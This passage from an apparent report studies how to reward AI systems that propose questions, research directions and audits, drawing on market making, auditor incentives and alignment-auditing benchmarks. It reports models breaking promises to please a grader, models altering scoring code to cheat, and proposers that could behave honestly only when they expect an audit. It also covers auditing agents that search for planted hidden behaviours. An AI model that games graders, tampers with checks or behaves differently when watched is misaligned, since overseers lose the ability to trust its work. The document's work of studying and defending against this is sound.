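*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes using a person's final view as the standard. One model, M, predicts the probability the person will give to U after reading all the arguments. A second model, Adv, writes an argument to move M's prediction as far as possible. M then predicts again, and the cycle repeats until the predictions stop changing. The person then reads all the arguments and states a probability. Training rewards M for predicting this probability accurately and Adv for how far each argument moves M's prediction. After training, the developers discard Adv and consult M.

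M works like the price in a prediction market, and Adv like a trader who profits by revealing new information. M forecasts the person's final view, so it shouldn't move much in response to an argument that later arguments will refute. In the earlier example of a true claim without its context, M should go straight to 20% instead of 40% if it predicts that Adv will reveal the context later. Hubinger also suggests attaching a copy of Adv to each argument, so that Adv can question the copy in the next round and earn a reward for exposing a lie.

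Adv's reward is the distance M moves. This is an absolute change, which rewards splitting, as described in earlier sections. Hubinger notes that Paul Christiano had rejected a similar scheme by Katja Grace because a liar could release information in tiny pieces. Hubinger responds by requiring Adv to be myopic, so it maximises only the reward for its current argument. He considers this an advantage of the proposal, because detecting whether a model plans ahead at all may be easier than measuring how far ahead it plans. The sponsor could also switch to KL divergence.

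Another objection raised in the discussion of the proposal is that training may never settle. Suppose U is how many of 100 coins landed heads, and the person counts every unseen coin as half a head. If Adv always revealed all the coins, M would learn to predict the right total at once, and Adv would earn nothing. Adv would do better to reveal coins only some of the time, so that M couldn't know how many the person would see. A model that ignored how its behavior affects M's training wouldn't do this, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that Adv will be such a model. Even if the predictions settle, they are only predictions of what a person would believe, and Hubinger acknowledges that people may find false arguments more convincing than true ones.

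*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested the procedure on 16 existing models without training them. Each model played both M and Adv, and there was no human judge. The study compared M's first and last answers on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. Accuracy rose by an average of 6% to 10% in the Qwen family, while average changes in the GPT and Llama families ranged from a 1% loss to a 5% gain. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. Some of the improvement may come from giving M more chances to think. The experiment didn't test deceptive arguments, which are the main danger when training rewards Adv for changing M's answers.

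### The marginal-value mechanism

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh extend market making from forecasts to any decision. Copies of one AI model take turns to contribute information, until a copy expects to lose by adding anything more. After each contribution, the sponsor records the action that the evaluator would now choose. At the end, the evaluator uses everything the copies have supplied to estimate the value V of each recorded action. If aₙ is the action after the nth contribution, the copy that made it earns

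E[V(aₙ) − V(aₙ₋₁) | all contributions] − cost of the nth contribution.

For a forecast scored by the logarithmic rule, this is the accuracy gain calculated with the evaluator's final belief in place of the outcome. A copy that left out important context would therefore lose reward once another copy supplied it, and splitting a contribution doesn't raise the total reward. To train a proposer this way, the sponsor could treat each question and its answer as one contribution and deduct from the reward for the work of answering.

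Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that in equilibrium, when every copy plans ahead correctly, the first copy supplies information that no later copy can profitably add to or rebut, and the others stay silent. Of all such contributions, the first copy picks the one that the evaluator values most on seeing it. The proof assumes that evaluators update correctly and that all copies know the same things. The number of turns also needs to be open-ended, because a fixed group of copies could agree on a misleading story and share the reward.

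The equilibrium can still leave the evaluator with the wrong decision. Suppose a council is inclined not to build flood barriers, and the model can submit a report showing that the council should build them. A rebuttal questioning the report's measurements costs little to make, and only a new survey could refute it. The right decision is worth 1 unit more than the wrong one, but the survey costs 100 units. If the first copy of the model submits the report, a second can earn 1 unit by rebutting it, and nobody will pay for the survey. The first copy therefore submits nothing, and the council makes the wrong decision. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an abstract version of this example and hope to show that such losses can't exceed the cost of defending the right information. They haven't proved it, and they haven't trained a model with the mechanism.

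### When the grader's belief is the reward

There is now direct evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to please its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. This is hard to observe because a model that follows its developers' wishes and one that pleases the grader act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete a coding task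 only by breaking the promise.

The researchers used early and late snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a single training run, without safety training. The table shows how often each snapshot broke its promise.

| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot's behaviour depended much more on the grader's apparent preferences. A similar trend appeared in harmless choices of coding style. Over four snapshots, the models increasingly chose the grader's preferred style over that of users or leadership, while their choices between users and leadership changed much less. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on coding tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points.

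These results come mostly from short coding tasks and a single training run of one model family. They show that reinforcement learning can have this effect, but not how strong the effect is in models that have had safety training. Højmark and colleagues expect the effect to grow as developers use more reinforcement learning, because pleasing the grader earns reward in almost every training environment.

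Rewarding a proposer for changing a grader's belief makes the problem worse because the reward depends entirely on the grader's opinion, whereas coding tests at least check something outside it. To find questions that matter to evaluators, a proposer has to predict what would change their minds, and the same skill helps it find loaded wording and one-sided background. If honest and slanted questions earn the same reward, training won't favour the honest ones. The Llama models that Hackenburg and colleagues optimised for persuasion became less accurate.

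Such a proposer could also defeat the random audits from the previous section, which deter staged answers only if the proposer can't tell which questions the sponsor will audit. If it can tell, it will ask honestly when it expects an audit and stage answers otherwise, which earns an average of 0.217 bits per question instead of 0.097. Keeping the choice of audits secret may not prevent this, because a model can tell from the wording whether U will resolve next month or in 2100, and the sponsor can only audit the first kind this way. Good behaviour on short-term questions is therefore weaker evidence about a trained model than about a human proposer.

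A sponsor that trains a proposer should reward it for accuracy gain on ultimate questions that have already resolved, not for belief movement. The model may still behave differently on long-term questions, so the sponsor should also test it on those. It could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues by training one copy on documents in which its grader rewards changes of mind and another on documents in which its grader rewards accuracy, then comparing the questions they propose about the same distant U. If the first copy's questions are more loaded or less useful, the proposer's honesty depends on what it has been taught earns a reward. Finding no difference would be less conclusive, because the model may not have learned from the documents or may have recognised the test.

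## Rewarding AI systems that propose research directions

A research proposal is a question that somebody has to spend money to answer, and the work may fail. With most forecasting questions, the sponsor only has to wait for the answer. Proposers of research also often leave the ultimate question unstated. A new way of testing language models, for example, might affect a dozen later decisions or none, and its value may not be clear for years. The previous section recommended training proposers on ultimate questions that have already resolved, but research proposals seldom come with one.

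### What a proposal is worth

A simple formula for the worth of a proposal is

worth = s × V − c,

where s is the chance that the study produces a usable answer, V is the value of that answer to the sponsor, and c is the cost. V can be the question's VOI multiplied by what a bit is worth to the sponsor, or the expected gain in a decision. Take the town council that gives a flood a 30% chance and could spend $5 million on barriers that would prevent $10 million of damage. It has two proposals. A modest survey would answer the question from the running example, which was worth $250,000 to the council. An ambitious model of the whole river would settle whether the flood is coming, which is worth 0.3 × $5 million = $1.5 million.

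| | Survey | River model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a usable answer | 90% | 25% |
| Value of the answer | $250,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Cost | $40,000 | $300,000 |
| Worth | $185,000 | $75,000 |

The survey wins, but the river model would win if its chance of success were above 32%. A proposer who persuades the council that the chance is 33% rather than 25% gets the money. The council can protect itself by paying for a pilot first. If a $20,000 pilot would show whether the river model can work, the river model proposal is worth 0.25 × ($1,500,000 − $300,000) − $20,000 = $280,000, more than the survey.

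In basic research, V comes mostly from how an answer helps later research. Carnehl and Schneider's *A Quest for Knowledge* (2021) studies this case. In its model, all questions are connected, so knowing one answer improves conjectures about others. The researcher chooses how novel a question to study and how intensely to study it, which determines the chance of success. The effort this takes depends on the question's novelty and on what people already know. More novelty isn't always better, because a question that closes a gap between two known results can improve conjectures more than one far from any known result.

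A much simpler model shows how the reward affects this choice. Suppose a question at distance d from existing knowledge has a success rate of e^(−d), and a success is worth d to the sponsor. A flat prize for any success leads the proposer to choose the question nearest to existing knowledge. A prize proportional to d leads the proposer to choose d = 1, where 37% of studies succeed and the expected value is 0.37. A sponsor that wants to encourage boldness might offer a prize proportional to d², but the proposer would then choose d = 2, where only 14% of studies succeed and the expected value falls to 0.27. The prize should therefore rise with d only as fast as the value of a success does.

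### Expert ratings before and after the work

The simplest reward is an expert's opinion of the written proposal. Two experiments at Stanford University tested how reliable such opinions are. In the first, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 language-processing researchers to write one idea each for a new way of prompting language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. Each human writer received $300, plus a $1,000 bonus for rated value if their idea was among the five that reviewers scored highest.

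A language model rewrote all the ideas in the same style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing where they came from. On a scale of 1 to 10, the AI ideas scored significantly higher for novelty than the human ideas (5.64 vs. 4.84), but their overall scores hardly differed. Overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (r = 0.85) and novelty (r = 0.73), but barely with feasibility (r = 0.10). Reviewers also agreed little with one another. When half of them picked out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

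*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports the second experiment, in which 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea. People had proposed 19 of the ideas and the AI agent had proposed 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers, which other researchers reviewed blind.

| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
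|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. They ended up lower, though these final differences were not significant when each idea counted once. Part of the larger fall may be luck, because the 24 AI ideas had an average expected effectiveness of 6.0, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the first experiment, while the 19 human ideas were slightly below the average for all the human ideas. If those differences were mostly reviewer noise, the AI ideas' extra fall in effectiveness was closer to 1.0 points than to the measured 1.8.

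Ratings hardly predicted outcomes within either group, which is the more worrying result for a sponsor. The correlation between the overall scores before and after the work was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. With so few projects, only a correlation above about 0.4 would have been significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link. But these results give no sign that paying for ideas according to their ratings would have led to better research.

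The reviewers' comments help explain why. Before the ideas were carried out, many reviewers assumed that the proposed methods would succeed. Reviewers praised one AI idea for a planned study with native speakers of several languages, but the researcher who carried out the idea used an automatic judge instead to save money. Human evaluations were replaced in this way for six AI ideas and no human ideas. Leaving those six out didn't change the conclusions, but a rating that ignores cost encourages proposers to promise expensive steps.

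The pattern seems to persist in models newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 90,000 proposals from six recent models. In blinded review, experts rated the proposals below human papers from 2026, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper scored worst, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that these were weak directions rather than missed opportunities. That may be right, but nobody carried out the proposals, and panels tend to penalise unusual judgements.

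Sponsors can at least make ratings more consistent. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI safety researchers individually scored model-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. For judgements that researchers held with strong confidence, estimated agreement rose from 53% before discussion to 68% afterwards. It reached 77% on the 92 pairs in the final benchmark, where the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five. Some of the early disagreement came from researchers misreading a proposal.

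### Rubrics, tournaments and citations

Expert time is too expensive for training, which needs thousands of scores. One substitute is a rubric, a checklist that a language model can write and apply. The grading prompt in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) requires the proposing model to cover every item without mentioning the rubric or praising its own plan, to guard against two obvious ways of impressing a grader. A rubric can check whether a plan has a budget and a control group, but not whether the method will work, which is the weakest point of AI proposals.

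Tournaments avoid absolute scores by comparing ideas with each other. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, combine a tournament with predicted citations. They first trained judges on 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, to pick the one with more citations. A small judge's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%, and a larger one reached 83%, slightly above GPT-5.4 Thinking. They then used the small judge to train a proposer. The proposer writes G follow-up ideas for a paper, the judge compares every pair, and each idea earns its win rate:

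reward = wins / (G − 1).

After training, the larger of two proposers beat its untrained version 81.5% of the time, as judged by a panel of three language models. Training with a judge that had never seen the citation data achieved 73.0%, so most of the gain came from competing for a judge's approval, and learning about citations added only 8.5 points. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody tested the ideas. The AI ideas at Stanford also looked better than the alternatives, but only until someone tried them, so the win rate is weak evidence of whether the research would be any good.

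Win rates also average 50% within every group, so eight worthless ideas earn as much in total as eight excellent ones. A sponsor can fix this by including a standard opponent, such as a past proposal of known value. Comparing every pair among 200 ideas would take 19,900 comparisons. The Stanford agent used a Swiss tournament, which pairs ideas with similar scores and would need only 500 comparisons for five rounds. When Si and his co-authors tried this on 1,200 conference submissions, the ten ranked highest by the tournament had an average review score of 6.42, and the ten ranked lowest averaged 4.69.

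Citations measure approval by a whole research community, but they favour popular topics and arrive late. A quicker measure is whether researchers pursue an idea. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) let models name up to five ideas and checked them against later papers. Qwen2.5, a family of small models, outscored GPT-4.1, but its ideas were broader and so probably easier to match. A proposer rewarded for such matches could learn to be vague. It would also get no reward for good directions that nobody else would have taken, though a sponsor would gain most from hearing about those.

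### Predicting experimental results

A reward based on predicted results at least depends on something other than the judges' taste. Until recently, language models were poor at such predictions. In the first Stanford experiment, the best AI judge agreed with the reviewers' ranking only 53% of the time. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) found that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance at predicting which of two research ideas would perform better, and proposed a specially trained system to address this.

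Current models are much better, at least on well-defined tasks. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) had models propose 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks, then compared predicted scores with real ones. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted correctly whether a change would help or hurt in 82% of cases, and its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the results. Under a simple statistical model, choosing the idea Claude ranks first brings √0.49, or 70%, of the gain from the best idea. The models' predictions did not favour their own ideas, but they underestimated large effects, which could lead a sponsor to undervalue the boldest proposals.

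Records of earlier experiments help further. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, gave Claude Opus 5 the results of past experiments in the same setting. This raised the average correlation between its predicted and actual rankings of new experiments from 0.51 to 0.77 across five settings. Records from other settings also helped, but less. When the model used its predictions to choose 24 experiments over several rounds, records from the same setting increased the best improvement it found by 15.8%.

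These experiments return a number within hours or days. Where no such number exists, AI judgement looks weaker. The best model in TASTE, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of pairs, compared with 77% for other researchers. The margin of error is about ten points, and the test predates Opus 5.5. Even a good predictor is risky as a reward, because training a proposer against it will favour ideas whose results the predictor overestimates. It is safer to use predictions to decide which experiments to run, and to base the reward on the results.

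### Paying for results

Models now choose experiments well when someone else sets the goal. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended AI research problems, with 40 hours on one processor for each. They only designed and interpreted experiments, while the same coding agent did all the programming. Compared with the best expert attempt on each problem, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The Stanford results are therefore no longer a fair guide to how well AI picks experiments. But *TasteVal* supplied the problems and a quick score, so it doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving.

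Training on results has had mixed success. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns written ideas into code and runs it. One task was to improve a method for training a small model in mathematics. The original method gave 48.0% accuracy. A search that fed successful ideas back to Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached 69.4%, slightly above the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. On a second task, a search cut the time to train a small language model from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the best human solution took about 2.1 minutes.

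The researchers also used the results as a reward for reinforcement learning. On the mathematics task, the average accuracy of a model's ideas rose from 25% to 34%, counting failed ideas as zero, but the best idea in each round did not improve. On the other task, two simple changes accounted for 51 of the first 128 ideas and 119 of 128 by the end of training.

The reward formula probably contributed to this. Suppose a simple change always runs and raises accuracy from 48% to 50%, while an ambitious one has a 40% chance of reaching 65% and otherwise fails to run. The simple change gets an average reward of 0.50 and the ambitious one 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.26. But a sponsor can discard a failed idea and keep the old method, so the expected improvement is 2 points from the simple change and 0.4 × 17 = 6.8 points from the ambitious one. Rewarding only improvement over the best result so far, minus the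 cost of the run, would rank the two correctly and give repeats no reward. This may not be enough to keep ideas varied, since penalising similar ideas produced no clear gain in the researchers' early attempts.

Paying for improvements rewards lucky runs, so the sponsor should repeat the winning experiments on new data. The sponsor must also watch for cheating. While developing their system, Si and his co-authors caught models several times changing the program so that it could see the words it was supposed to predict. They then locked the scoring code. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor check every submission and confirmed its findings by hand. The most common violation was training on data reserved for validation. No final submission from the leading models broke the rules.

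### Asking proposers to rank their own ideas

Models can write thousands of research ideas, which makes it impossible to run them all. The first Stanford agent wrote 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. Machine-learning conferences have a similar problem with papers, and one response is to use what authors know about their own work. *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (Su, 2021) describes the isotonic mechanism, in which an author with several submissions ranks them from best to worst before seeing any reviews. The organisers then adjust the review scores to fit that order, keeping the sum of the squared changes as small as possible.

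In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, Su and Su give the example of an author whose four papers score 8, 7, 4 and 3, but who thinks the third is better than the second. The 7 and the 4 contradict this ranking, so both become 5.5, their average, and the other scores stay the same.

The main theorem is that authors do best by ranking their papers honestly if their benefit is the sum of a non-decreasing convex function of each adjusted score. Convex means that each extra point is worth at least as much as the one before. The proof also assumes that authors know the true order and that review errors follow the same pattern for all their papers. A false ranking tends to pull scores together, which can't help someone with convex benefits. Suppose two papers deserve 7 and 4, and the author earns $100 for every point above 5. An honest ranking earns $200, while a false one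 turns both scores into 5.5 and earns $100. If the author instead earns a flat $100 for every paper above 5, the false ranking earns twice as much as the honest one. The theorem doesn't cover authors who care only about how many papers a conference accepts, because their benefit is much like this flat payment.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has run pilot studies since 2023 in which authors rank their own submissions. In the first, 1,342 authors ranked 2,592 submissions. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024) reports that review scores adjusted using these rankings had substantially lower errors than raw scores, with a paper's other reviews standing in for its true quality. According to Su and Su, the papers that authors ranked highest received twice as many citations over 16 months as those they ranked lowest. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17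 were their authors' first choice. Authors may promote their favourites more, which would explain part of this difference. The pilots show that authors know a lot about their papers, but because the rankings didn't affect the reviews, they don't show whether authors would still rank honestly if they did.

ICML chose to use the adjusted scores cautiously for its 2026 conference. When the adjusted and original scores differ a lot, ICML alerts the organisers, who can look for another reviewer. It doesn't tell them whether the author thinks the original score is too high or too low.

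The mechanism could reduce the profit from flooding a sponsor with proposals. Suppose someone submits 100 worthless proposals that deserve a 4, and the sponsor pays for every point above 5. Each proposal receives one review with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, about the same as at Stanford. The proposer would earn about 31 points in total through luck alone, more than ten times the 3 points for one excellent proposal with a score of 8. If the proposer has to rank all 100 in strict order beforehand, the adjustment averages out about 95% of the squared error, and the expected total falls to 4 points at most. The ranking has to be strict because under ICML's rules, authors who call all their papers equal keep their original scores. The sponsor also has to prevent proposers from splitting their ideas among many names.

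But ranking can't replace screening. The adjustment leaves a proposer's average score unchanged, so it can't show that the whole batch is bad, and someone still has to review every idea. Ranking also requires a proposer that can identify its best ideas. In the Stanford study, the AI's 49 top choices included only 17 of the 49 that a human expert picked from the same pool. Opus 5.5's predictions suggest that newer models are better at judging their own ideas, at least in machine learning.

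### A recommended scheme

No study has tested the following scheme as a whole. It is an inference from the evidence above.

1. The sponsor publishes the decisions or ultimate questions it cares about and what progress on each is worth. For every proposal, the proposer names one of them, the possible results, what each result would change, and the cost.
2. Each proposer registers under one verified identity, pays a small fee per proposal and ranks its proposals in strict order. For a model in training, the fee is a deduction from its reward. The sponsor merges duplicates and reviews only the top few from each proposer.
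3. A rubric removes proposals that lack a control, hide costs or depend on data that doesn't exist. Passing it earns nothing.
4. Experts and models with records of past experiments estimate the chance of success and the value of each result. Experts discuss their disagreements before giving final estimates. The sponsor uses these estimates to choose proposals, not to pay proposers.
5. The sponsor funds pilots for the most promising proposals and for a few drawn at random, because randomised investigation keeps the estimates honest. It then funds full studies where the pilot raises the expected worth enough.
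6. A separate team repeats successful studies. The sponsor pays the proposer a fixed share of the improvement over the best earlier result, or of the accuracy gain on the ultimate question, after subtracting the study's cost. A model in training can bear the full cost of a failure. Human proposers mostly can't, so for them a failure counts as zero.
7. If the value will take years to appear, the sponsor holds back part of the payment until later work uses the result. Citations can help to identify such work but shouldn't set the amount.

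## Rewarding AI systems that propose audits

An audit proposal describes a test of an AI system, or of the organisation that runs it, and states what each possible result would show. U is usually whether the system has a serious flaw, and Q is whether the test will raise an alarm. Audits need their own payment rules because whoever runs the test has some control over the result, and the company under audit has a strong interest in it.

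Suppose evaluators give a new model a 10% chance of having a serious flaw. A proposed test raises an alarm in 80% of flawed systems and in 5% of sound ones. Among 1,000 such models, 100 would be flawed, and the test would catch 80 of them. It would also raise 45 false alarms among the 900 sound models. An alarm therefore raises the probability of a flaw to 80/125 = 64%, and a clean result lowers it to 20/875 = 2.3%. The test's value is

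VOI = 0.469 − (0.125 × 0.943 + 0.875 × 0.157) = 0.214 bits.

| Payment in bits | After an alarm | After a clean result | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated value | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| Belief movement | 1.238 | 0.067 | 0.214 |
| Entropy reduction | −0.474 | 0.312 | 0.214 |

Under belief movement, the reward for an alarm is 18 times the reward for a clean result. As long as evaluators trust the stated error rates, a tester who always reported an alarm would earn almost six times the honest average. Entropy reduction favours clean results instead, and a tester who always reported one would earn 46% more than an honest tester. Testers may be able to favour the better-rewarded result without lying, since a model's output is often ambiguous and somebody has to decide how strictly to read it. Accuracy gain would penalise both habits, but it cannot be calculated until U resolves, which may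 never happen because it is rarely possible to prove that a model is sound.

### Paying for the proposal before the test

A proposer rewarded by rated value earns the same whatever the test finds, so it has no stake in the result. Ratings were a poor basis for paying for research proposals, but with audits the sponsor can measure most of what goes into the rating. It can run the proposed test on models with known flaws and on models it has good reason to think are sound, and count the alarms in each group. The evaluators then have to judge only the 10% prior.

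Without that measurement, proposers would exaggerate, because claiming that the test catches 95% of flaws with 1% false alarms would raise its VOI from 0.214 to 0.380 bits. The false-alarm rate deserves particular care because sound models outnumber flawed ones nine to one. With 80% detection, the test is worth 0.330 bits if it never raises a false alarm, but 0.136 bits if it flags 14% of sound models. A trial on 20 sound models can't reliably distinguish these cases, since a test with a 14% false-alarm rate would raise no false alarms in about one such trial in 20.

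Someone other than the proposer should then run the test. A proposer who ran it would want it to look effective, because that would help get the next proposal accepted. The risk is greater with a trained model, because reinforcement learning can teach a model to please its grader. A model rewarded for raising alarms could learn to produce transcripts that only look alarming.

The sponsor should also consider the tests it has already run when it rates each proposal. After one clean result, a second test with the same error rates provides only 0.059 bits, and even that figure assumes the two tests' errors are independent.

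### Bounties for confirmed flaws

Software companies have long paid bounties to outsiders who report security flaws. They pay only for flaws they confirm, so a false alarm earns nothing. But a false alarm costs the sender very little, and the company still has to check it. Suppose an AI-written report costs $1 to produce and a confirmed flaw earns $1,000. Sending the report is profitable on average if it has more than a one-in-1,000 chance of being right. If each check takes $100 of an expert's time, the company could spend close to $100,000 on checks for every real flaw.

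This has already happened on a smaller scale. The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January 2026, explaining that bounties give people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems (TechRadar, *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*). In July, GitHub split its bounty programme into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). In the autumn, Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source reward programme (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*). Google had warned in March about invented bugs and trivial findings, and Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, writes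 that invalid submissions had overwhelmed the reviewers.

According to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post from the project, curl now receives reports at about twice the 2025 rate, although it no longer pays for them. Almost all involve AI, and 15% to 16% describe real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the flood of AI reports. Ending the bounty may have driven away the people who sent the worst reports, but AI tools also improved over the same months, and the project changed the platform it uses for reports. Curl's experience shows that AI can produce many useful reports, though how much harm the bounty did remains unclear.

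A refundable deposit would discourage hopeless reports while keeping the reward. If senders lost $50 whenever the company rejected a report, the report in the example would be worth sending only if it had about a 5% or greater chance of being accepted.

A deposit doesn't stop bounties from drawing hunters to systems that everyone already distrusts. If evaluators already gave a model a 90% chance of being flawed, the same test would be worth 0.170 bits, less than in the original example, but it would be nine times as likely to win a bounty. Bounties also pay nothing for clean results, which account for 28% of the test's value in the original example.

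### Auditors paid by the company they audit

Most professional auditors receive a fee from the company they examine, which usually also chooses them. In theory the fee doesn't depend on the findings, but a lenient auditor is more likely to be hired again.

The best evidence on this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which must have their pollution audited every year. For *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured pollution soon after the auditors did and found that 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, well under the estimated cost of taking the samples, so some auditors probably didn't take them all. Under the existing rules, auditors could already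 work at a factory for no more than three consecutive years and could lose their licence for dishonesty.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers chose the auditor at random.
- A central fund paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

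Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report false compliance, and the factories cut their pollution. Some audit firms worked under both systems, and the difference held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's audits under one system with its audits under the other. Dishonesty therefore depended more on the terms of the job than on who took it. The experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

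Other studies suggest that the main problem is letting the audited party choose its auditor. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, auditors were more lenient when the supplier under audit both chose and paid them, but not when it only paid them. The lenient auditors seem to have been returning a favour, since they didn't have a higher opinion of the supplier's conduct. Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement* describes an Italian reform that replaced auditors chosen by mayors with randomly assigned ones. Municipal surpluses and debt repayments improved, especially where the risk of collusion had been high.

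A compromised audit can still be better than none. *Watchdogs or Accomplices?* (Choudhary and Gupta, 2025) studies Indian companies affected by a change in the revenue threshold for compulsory audits. It estimates that third-party audits raise tax payments by about 45% on average, despite the auditors' conflicts of interest.

### Paying testers to find planted flaws

A tester paid a flat fee by a neutral fund has no reason to be lenient, but also no reason to work hard. In the example, a tester who reports a clean result without running anything will be right 90% of the time. The repeated readings in Gujarat dealt with this problem by checking the auditors' work. Duflo and colleagues compare these readings to a contract Rahman proposed in 2012, in which the employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it.

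The sponsor of an AI audit can plant flaws in some models and mix them with sound ones. Suppose a tester examines 50 of each without knowing which is which, earns $100 for every planted flaw found and loses $100 for every alarm on a sound model. A tester who runs the example test honestly earns $3,750 on average, while one who always reports an alarm or always reports a clean result earns nothing. The penalty is essential because an auditor can reach a perfect detection rate by flagging everything. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) makes this point, and its protocol calls for the false-alarm rate alongside the detection rate.

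Planting a flaw also settles U in advance, so the sponsor can pay for accuracy immediately. But planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. The evidence so far comes from auditing games, in which researchers measure how often auditors find a planted behaviour. These games don't show how auditors would respond to being paid for finding it.

### How well AI agents audit other models

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, July 2025) reports results for three agents that choose their tests in different ways. The first designs a test for a behaviour that a researcher describes, which is close to the proposer's job. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. The second forms its own theories about what might be wrong. It found a model's hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated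 on an early theory. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The third searches for anything worrying by holding hundreds of conversations at once. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person still had to review many suspicious transcripts.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *AuditBench*, with 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and doesn't readily disclose it. The auditor, an agent based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target and use one additional tool.

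| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second model writes varied openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
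| Adjusting the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all use a second model to generate many different tests. When the agent had to write its own inputs for the same techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the text-continuation tool, the agent never used it. Choosing tests was therefore a large part of the difficulty, which is a reason to reward good proposals separately.

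Giving the agent someone else's findings could narrow its search. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to follow up on ideas from the summaries. They identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but they identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60 for chat alone. A sponsor that ranked the two approaches by overall success would drop Petri and more often miss the behaviour that Petri is best at finding. The sponsor can avoid this by rating each test on what it adds to the others.

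The success rates also don't account for false alarms. An agent could make ten guesses about each model, and one correct guess counted as success however many of the others were wrong. Since all 56 models had a planted behaviour, the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would report a flaw in a sound one. With a 10% prior probability of a flaw, an auditor that finds 58% of flaws provides 0.123 bits of information if it raises false alarms for 5% of sound models, but only 0.022 bits if it does so for 30%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that adjusting models towards honesty often made them report faults they didn't have, which the agent then pursued.

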